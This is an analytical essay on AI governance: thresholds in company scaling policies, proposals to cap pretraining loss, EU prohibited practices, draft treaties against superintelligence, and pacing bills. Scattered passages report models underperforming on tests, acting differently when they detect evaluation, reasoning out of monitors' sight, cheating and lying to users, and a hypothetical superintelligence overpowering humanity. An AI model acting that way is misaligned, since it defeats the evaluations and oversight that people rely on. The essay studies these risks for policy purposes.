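The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's capability thresholds. A model that had crossed a threshold needed stronger safeguards before release. One threshold was the ability to significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

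OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, meaning help beyond what they could have got from the tools available in 2021. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". A model reaches the first level for weapons if it helps people with low or moderate resources in a way that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

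All three thresholds are standards in Kaplow's terms, because none contains a number and somebody has to decide what counts as significant, meaningful or severe. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to describing the danger. But no test of a model can measure expected harm, because an evaluator would also have to estimate how many people want to carry out such an attack and what else might stop them.

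### One model from test to safeguard

Anthropic used to group its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025 it released every model under level 2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights from opportunistic thieves. Level 3 safeguards had to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing for level 3 when its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need it.

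The next large model was Claude Opus 4. Evaluators can test whether a model helps people make weapons by giving novices a simulated task, letting only some of them use the model, and comparing their success, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. In Anthropic's trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, according to the company's published results.

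The model clearly helped, but a better plan on paper is still far from a weapon. In a statement reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, only that it could no longer clearly rule this out. It had ruled this out for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that, under the policy, failing to show that a model was far enough below the threshold had the same consequence as crossing it. Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 under level 3.

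Additional programs checked conversations in real time and blocked detailed help with weapons. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that the company also restricted outbound network traffic. A large model's weights fill an enormous file, so a thief who has to copy it slowly is more likely to be caught.

It was practical for Anthropic to treat the model as over the threshold when it was unsure, because the safeguards were ready and the company could still sell the model. The same rule would be much harder to follow if it required the company to stop work for a year.

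### The zone of ambiguity

Opus 4 turned out to be typical. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, from February 2026, Anthropic wrote that fixed capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the tests could not establish whether they had crossed it. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as an example. Its models passed most of the quick, easy tests, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high either, because answering questions about viruses is easier than growing one.

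A trial in a real laboratory would reveal more, but it can take months, and by then the company may have a newer model. Nobody can ethically test the whole process of making a weapon, so evaluators test parts of it. This makes them more likely to conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold, because one missing or doubtful step is enough for that conclusion, while showing that it has crossed requires evidence about every step.

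In 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could help with known chemical and biological weapons but fell short of the threshold for new ones, and it added protections against both. The extra caution was sensible but voluntary, and a less careful developer could have seen the same results and done nothing. Thresholds for individual steps toward a weapon would leave developers less discretion. For example, a developer could promise to strengthen its safeguards if a model halved the time novices needed for one laboratory procedure.

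Developers are also running out of tests that their models fail. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and others built harder tests to show that their models were below dangerous thresholds, and how models had begun to reach the top of the available scales by early 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Once a model passes nearly everything on a test, evaluators can't use that test to measure how much more the model could do.

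Anthropic wrote that its uncertainty had also weakened the case for joint action. It could add safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but uncertainty was a poor argument for asking competitors to do the same.

### Who decides, and who can move the line

The developer usually judges its own model, so the people who apply the rule are also responsible for the company's sales. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" approved or rejected the case that a model was below a threshold, according to a comment on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises and the company's leaders decide.

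AI companies can also rewrite their own frameworks without outside approval, whereas Britain's embryo regulator cannot change the 14-day limit without Parliament. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and explain important changes to their frameworks, but it does not set the thresholds. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

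Anthropic has already changed the status of its thresholds. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* places the table of thresholds and safeguards among recommendations for the whole industry, which bind nobody until others accept them. The 2025 policy had made the safeguards Anthropic's own commitment, although it too let the company lower them if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent measures. In April 2026 Anthropic also clarified its threshold for AI research, which concerns AI that doubles the rate of progress, after readers found the wording unclear. The company said the substance had not changed.

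Whether AI progress has doubled in speed depends on where the comparison starts, even though a doubling sounds easier to check than "meaningful assistance". *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, gives two of the company's own estimates of how much faster its models' scores were rising. Growth was 1.86 times as fast as before, just short of a doubling, if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6.

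In October 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated with access to Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because publishing it might have helped other developers move faster.

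On 10 November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on observations of current ones. The outside review had corrected the company's account, but the public could not check the strongest evidence, and METR had no power to impose consequences.

### How pretraining loss works

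During pre-training, a model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The developer gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate". After doing this for every token, the developer takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

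loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If the model gave the three correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the negative logarithms would be about 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss would be their average, about 1.03. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. Researchers also express the loss as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 2.8, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

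GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The seemingly small drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37 to 47 per cent.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

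In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, although they would show competitors where the company stood. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a concrete milestone. Such a limit would cap a model's predictive ability and, like a moratorium, would end once its condition was met.

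Loss has several advantages over a set of capability tests. A single number covers a wide range of abilities, including some that nobody has thought to test. It is slower to reach its limit than ordinary test scores are. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which can introduce dangerous behaviour.

OpenAI's figures, which Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, suggested that such a limit could matter soon. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss on text from OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship in November, had a loss of 0.761. At the new rate, the next models would reach 0.70 in under five months,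 compared with nearly three years at the old rate.

The sudden change may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is mostly a delayed gain. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be a product of the measurement. The post calls this unlikely, but notes that OpenAI admitted using only a small amount of test text.

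Losses are even harder to compare across companies, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way and tests its models on different text. An outside body could partly solve this problem by giving every developer the same test.

### Equal losses and unequal abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool because it helps developers forecast how strong a model will be, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most damaging is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

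Kaplan's examples pair each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale. The examples appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the reply. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their losses cannot be compared.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
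|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. An agreement among companies not to go below a loss of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. The link between loss and capability can fail within pre-training too. Veličković (2026) offers evidence that developers should not blindly trust perplexity when choosing between models.

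Kaplan also argued that a limit on loss could make models less safe, because developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning on weaker base models. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and if one of them rewards the wrong behaviour, intensive training can strengthen that behaviour. Kaplan compared four recent Claude models that had gone through later training together. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better, the smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67.

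The evidence is weak because it comes from four models from one company, and Kaplan called it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with lower losses can do more of their reasoning without writing it down where monitors can read it. Kaplan accepted that this was happening but thought monitors would improve along with the models. Nobody has yet shown which danger is greater.

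### Gaming a limit and storing up progress

A developer can make a model's loss look worse without making the model much less useful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives the extreme example of a model trained never to write the letter Z. The model gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero. Loss is calculated from the negative logarithm of the probability, which is infinite at zero, so one such token in the test would make the loss infinite, however capable the model was at everything else.

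An auditor would notice that trick, but others are harder to classify. A company could divide text into tokens differently or train a model to predict several tokens at once, perhaps for good technical reasons. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and sometimes train the model briefly to reveal abilities that its developer had hidden. Even then, experts might disagree about whether a change was a trick.

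According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a developer loses little by worsening its model's pretraining loss, because customers do not pay for a low one. To lower the model's capability score, the developer would have to sell a worse product, make the model underperform in tests or lie about the results. Developers therefore have more to lose by gaming capability scores, though they could still do it.

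Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, expect companies to relabel their work. They would limit the computing power spent on improving AI and count doubtful activities towards the limit. Their definition is deliberately over-inclusive because they think missing work that speeds up progress is worse than restricting some work that does not. They still exempt certain safety research and product work, so somebody would have to police those exemptions.

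A limit on loss has another weakness even if everybody obeys it. Researchers could keep discovering better training methods that the limit prevented them from using. Larsen and colleagues call this stored progress an overhang. If the limit ended or one company broke it, models could very quickly improve to nearly the level they would have reached without the limit. Someone could also steal the unused methods and give them to a developer outside the agreement. If gw's account of OpenAI is right, the company's sharp improvement in 2026 is an example of stored progress being released.

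Larsen and colleagues do not treat this as decisive. Most ways of slowing AI store up some kind of progress, and the benefit of the extra time may outweigh the harm from the later rush. A limit on training loss would also store up less progress than a limit on all capabilities, since developers could still use reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning might let them build an AI that does research better than any human, without lowering the loss. The group therefore supports Pachocki's idea as part of a wider agreement, with a competent third party to judge compliance. Pachocki did not say who that third party would be.

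### The closer the measure, the later the reading

| Measure | When developers can read it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Estimated before training | Better algorithms and data |
| Pretraining loss | During and after pre-training | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Capability score | After training | Dangers that the tests do not cover |
| Trial with novices | Weeks or months after training | Skilled attackers and real conditions |

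Each successive row of the table describes something closer to the harm that worries regulators, but developers can measure it only later, and the result is easier to dispute. Two engineers with the same records should agree on how many operations a training run used, but they may disagree about whether a trial with a few dozen novices shows "meaningful" help. Warnock's committee faced a milder version of this choice when it counted days instead of examining embryos. Days after fertilisation track an ordinary embryo's development quite closely, whereas compute and loss have become unreliable guides to what a model can do.

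A score that ranks models correctly may still be a poor basis for a threshold. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the measurement from the ability it measures, and that ability from what people care about. The links between these are loose, so a higher score can show that one model is probably more capable than another, but not that a model ten points higher is twice as dangerous or that the danger begins at a score of 180.

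Anthropic's answer is to use several measures at different times. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, then look at capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much of the company's research AI does with little human involvement. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise calls for as much attention to AI's share of research and to progress in monitoring as to the usual scores. Using more measures makes it harder to cheat on all of them, but companies would need to agree on what to do when the measures conflict.

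Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's, to test models before release. Anthropic has also proposed a waiting period after it trains a new frontier model, during which the model could not help with research on more capable AI. That would give evaluators time to run slower tests before the company used the model to build its successor.

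## AI prohibitions in force and proposed

Compute thresholds and company frameworks let developers train and sell powerful models if they take the required precautions. Outright bans are rarer. The European Union bans certain uses of AI, and campaigners want governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

### Forbidden uses in the European Union

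Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI for certain practices. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. One banned practice is social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. A city could break this rule by using AI to deny people housing because of their parking fines. Article 5 also bans employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

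Some of these bans contain thresholds, expressed in words instead of numbers. *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an independent guide, notes that the ban on manipulation applies only if a technique materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A social media feed designed to hold people's attention is therefore not automatically illegal. By contrast, the ban on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet applies regardless of harm or benefit. Police may use live facial recognition in public places for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, but normally need permission first.

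The Act's preamble justifies the bans on the grounds that these practices "contradict Union values", including human dignity and equality. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a legal study, interprets this as an irrebuttable presumption that the practices currently have no lawful beneficial use in Europe. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover (Pingen, 2025), more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on large models.

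The same Act sets a compute threshold for models instead of banning them, probably because legislators knew much more about the uses it prohibits than about the dangers of models. They could say who suffers from social scoring and how, and the harm does not depend on the size of the model, since a simple program can score people. Most uses of a large model are lawful, and nobody can list its dangers in advance. A ban would have deprived the public of help with translation and programming to prevent harms that might never occur. The Act therefore requires developers to investigate the risks of models above the threshold.

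In July 2026 the EU amended Article 5 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* to ban AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The European Commission had not proposed these bans. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, member states' governments introduced them in March 2026, and the European Parliament adopted a similar text at about the same time. Companies had to comply by 2 December 2026, 22 months after the Act's first bans took effect.

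The new ban covers "nudifier" apps, which are designed to undress people in photographs. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that it also covers other systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate safety measures". A ban on one use can therefore apply to a general image generator, but somebody must judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

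A ban on uses offers little protection against a model that escapes its developer's control before it is sold. People who fear that outcome want to ban the development itself.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supported building it. The statement's signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the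 political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

Signatories disagreed about what the statement proposed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and not a temporary pause. The proposed prohibition is a moratorium with no end date. It would lift once there was scientific consensus and public support, but the statement does not explain how to measure either. The prohibition could therefore last indefinitely, or end as soon as a government announced that the conditions had been met.

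In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have counted everyone except the 5 per cent who supported the unregulated status quo, so his figure probably includes people who had no opinion or only wanted some regulation.

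### Draft treaties and their numbers

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty that would put such a prohibition into effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) begins by banning countries from developing superintelligence "by any means", without setting a numerical threshold. It defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

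No inspector could safely test a model for that ability. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation has "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". It would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and obtain written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller training runs would need no approval. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Officials could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

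Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore propose a ceiling on compute, which they call "an available proxy". They set the ceiling low to allow for better algorithms, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025.

Other proposals set the ceiling at different levels. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026, four of which include numerical ceilings: the MIRI draft; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre; and the "pause button" plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025).

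| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Prohibition above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitoring above the speed of 16 Nvidia H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, prohibition above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, prohibition above 10²⁰ |

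The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest, which reflects how little anyone knows about where the danger begins. The numbers are also provisional. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ as an example of an initial ceiling and want experts to revise it regularly. They reject capability tests as the main limit because a test cannot reveal a danger nobody has thought of. They would still use broad tests to adjust the ceiling, lowering it if a new model matched the previous best with less compute.

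The speed limits give inspectors time to notice an illegal training run. At Miotti's maximum of 10¹⁹ operations a second, a developer would need a little over three years to reach 10²⁷ operations. At Aguirre's maximum, it would take just under four months. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the MIRI draft's lower limit in a week but would need two years to reach its upper limit.

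### Why a ban on something unbuilt becomes a ceiling

These drafts all start from a wish to forbid something and end with a number. The reasoning behind that step is roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can tell before training whether a particular model would be superintelligent.
2. A prohibition that applied only to the finished model would come too late.
3. Governments must therefore stop an earlier step that inspectors can recognise.
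4. The easiest step to recognise and measure in advance is a large training run.
5. An enforceable ban on superintelligence is therefore a ceiling on training compute.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives good reasons for the second premise. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models are only about a terabyte, so anyone can copy them, and a government could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

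The general purpose criterion in the Biological Weapons Convention, an apparent counterexample to the argument, works without a numerical threshold because weapon-makers and vaccine-makers have different purposes. It covers even organisms that nobody has made yet. But advocates of a ban on superintelligence fear an accident, which even a well-meaning developer could cause. A purpose test would not separate dangerous laboratories from safe ones, since nearly all of them say they want to benefit humanity.

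The two treaties are closer in how they treat quantity. Under the convention, an amount of anthrax that no peaceful purpose could justify is evidence of a weapons programme. The MIRI draft treats an unauthorised training run above the ceiling as evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. However, the draft fixes the amount in advance, while the convention leaves it to judgement and provides no inspectors to assess it.

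Human cloning is a harder counterexample, because governments banned it before anyone had done it and needed no proxy. They could do so because the last step in cloning a person is placing the embryo in a woman, which a doctor can recognise. A developer may not know which training run will produce a superintelligent model. The argument's first premise therefore matters more than the fact that superintelligence has not been built, because a ban needs no number if people can recognise the forbidden act before they complete it. Mirror life presents the same difficulty as superintelligence, since officials must decide which components come too close to a living cell.

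A ceiling is also not enough by itself, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under a ceiling of 10²⁴ in a little over four years at the slower rate, or just over one year at the faster rate.

The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training across many small sites. An international body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. The draft sets no numerical threshold for these decisions, so reviewers would have to rely on judgement, as under the American policy on dangerous pathogen research. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. The Act made information about nuclear weapons secret from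 the moment anyone produced it. Whether the government can constitutionally apply that rule to private researchers is still unresolved.

### Banning self-improvement

Some campaigners would ban the process of recursive self-improvement rather than a product. In this process, an AI system improves the methods used to build its successor, which then improves them further. A ban would address the fear that progress could become too fast for people to supervise.

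Lorica (2026), a technology writer who is sceptical of new AI regulation, doubts in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that anyone could say what such a ban covers. Lorica asks whether it would apply to an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training program, or to an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. Both help to produce a better model, but both are ordinary engineering, so a definition that included them would stop much of the industry's daily work. If the definition covered only AI working without any human involvement, companies could easily avoid it by having an employee approve each step.

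*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. An auditor can check a date much more easily than the degree of self-improvement. Someone would still have to define AI research, but a mistake in the definition would matter less because the rule only delays the use of a new model.

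### The case for prohibition and the case against

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". Scher and colleagues explain that a model's behaviour emerges from training rather than from goals its developers write into it, and that developers cannot reliably tell what its goals are afterwards. Current models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. If a system able to overpower humanity had the wrong goals, nobody would have a chance to correct the mistake.

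Scher and colleagues admit that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies, but think superintelligence is an exception. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable", they write, noting that the nuclear industry guards against much smaller risks.

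Survey answers about an unprecedented event are guesses. The argument for a ban can hold even if they are inaccurate, provided that the risk is far from negligible and that a ban would reduce it more than the alternatives would. Most of the objections concern the second condition.

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up useful abilities and hurt the industry and financial markets. Existing models would remain available and specialised research could continue, but general models have recently produced important mathematics, and stronger ones might make important advances in medicine. How much this loss matters depends on how long the ban lasts, which Scher and colleagues expect might be decades.

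A ban in one country might not stop its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. They conclude that the ban must be global, enforced by sanctions and, if those fail, by other action to disrupt forbidden projects. They conceded in 2025 that governments lacked the political will for this. Lifland and colleagues answer that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. The United States would then give up less by slowing down, but it would still give up something.

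Governments or companies could also continue in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100 chips, but they cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. On the MIRI draft's assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. A hundred chips, which fit in a shipping container, could do it in four months. The same hundred chips would need more than three centuries to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the strictest ceiling, 10²⁴, is also the easiest to break unnoticed.

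Looking for hidden work would require intrusive powers. The MIRI draft suggests interviewing AI researchers, monitoring where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Critics see a risk of authoritarian abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that without a ban, perhaps one to ten people could control a superintelligence, which would concentrate far more power. This reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to obey its owners and to arrive soon, since otherwise the surveillance would begin long before the danger.

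### Pacing, approval and the power to block

Several proposals made in 2026 would slow the most advanced AI development without banning it indefinitely. In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not specify when to use those tools, which probably made it easier for people with different views of the danger to sign.

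Lifland and colleagues published four options a week later. The simplest is a temporary halt, during which companies would use all their compute to run existing models. The second sets minimums rather than maximums. For example, a company might have to devote at least 70 per cent of its compute to serving customers and 25 per cent to safety research whose code and results it published, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. The third is the age limit on models that do AI research.

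Their preferred long-term option is to limit risk itself, as judged by independent assessors. For example, a company would have to keep the risk of existential catastrophe it creates below 1 per cent a month. This would measure the danger itself instead of a proxy, but nobody can yet estimate such a risk that precisely. The limit is also less cautious than it looks, because a company that stayed just under it for a year would create a total risk of about 11 per cent, more than the level that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable.

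Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block a risky training run, and a much stronger model could not help build its successor until a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days had passed. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

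A power to block individual models resembles licensing more than a ban. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a gradual route to licensing. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval before training and again before release, much as rocket companies need approval before a launch. Compute would determine which models needed approval, and regulators would decide each case on the evidence.

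By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to let the government block dangerous AI models, according to Transformer's overview, *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law. All three would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | What distinguishes it |
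|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for harm their models cause unintentionally to third parties |

The MONITOR Act would reverse the usual default by barring developers from releasing an advanced model until the government approved it. Developers could still train the model and use it internally, where a dangerous system might first cause trouble. The SAFE AI Act would go further in one respect by letting the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law.

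## Whether a threshold costs less than a ban

One possible reason why governments choose thresholds is that bans cost society more. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most work in the field is valuable.
2. Regulators can pick out the dangerous part tolerably well.
3. Society can bear the harm from the dangerous work that regulators miss.
4. A threshold therefore costs society less than a ban.

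### A worked example

Suppose scientists propose 1,000 projects, each worth one unit to society. Ten are dangerous, and each of those causes an average loss of L units if it goes ahead. For example, a project with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a 200,000-unit disaster has an L of 200. With no rule, every project goes ahead and society gains 1,000 − 10L. A ban yields zero, since it stops the benefits along with the harm.

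Under a threshold, 50 projects go to review, and each review uses 0.1 units, for a total of five. Reviewers stop eight of the ten dangerous projects, so society loses the eight units those projects would have produced. The other two go ahead, and each subtracts L from the total. The threshold therefore yields 1,000 − 5 − 8 − 2L, or 987 − 2L.

| Loss from each dangerous project (L) | No rule | Threshold | Ban |
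|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 985 | 0 |
| 50 | 500 | 887 | 0 |
| 200 | −1,000 | 587 | 0 |
| 600 | −5,000 | −213 | 0 |

The threshold is the best choice when L is between about 1.6 and 494. Below that range, the burden of the reviews outweighs the harm they prevent. Above it, the harm from the two missed projects outweighs the benefit of all the permitted work.

In general, suppose there are N projects worth b each, and D of them are dangerous. Regulators review F projects at a cost of c each and stop S of the dangerous ones. The threshold beats a ban when

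(D − S) × L < (N − S) × b − F × c

A threshold does better than a ban if the harm from the dangerous projects that slip through is smaller than the value of everything that goes ahead, minus the cost of the reviews. This assumes that reviewers approve every harmless project. Each one they stop by mistake loses another b, which usually matters much less than missing a dangerous project.

The formula fits the bans on human cloning, in which societies gave up almost nothing, and the American decision to register laboratories that handle anthrax instead of closing them.

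Expensive reviews are tolerable if few projects need them. If each review cost a full unit, ten times the earlier figure, the threshold would still beat a ban until L reached 471. Reviewing all 1,000 projects at that price would use up the entire benefit. Rules that cover a whole field can be costly, although it is unclear how much such rules contributed to the rising cost of research on anthrax and Ebola.

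### Doubts about the benefits and the proxy

Smajdor's complaint about embryo research, that the people who describe the benefits also gain from them, applies to other fields. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) assume that a developer wants to take a technology further than society would, because the developer gets an outsized share of the gains or other people bear some of the harm. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes a related imbalance, in which the costs of preventing harm are usually tangible and fall on identifiable people soon, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, more widely spread and usually come later.

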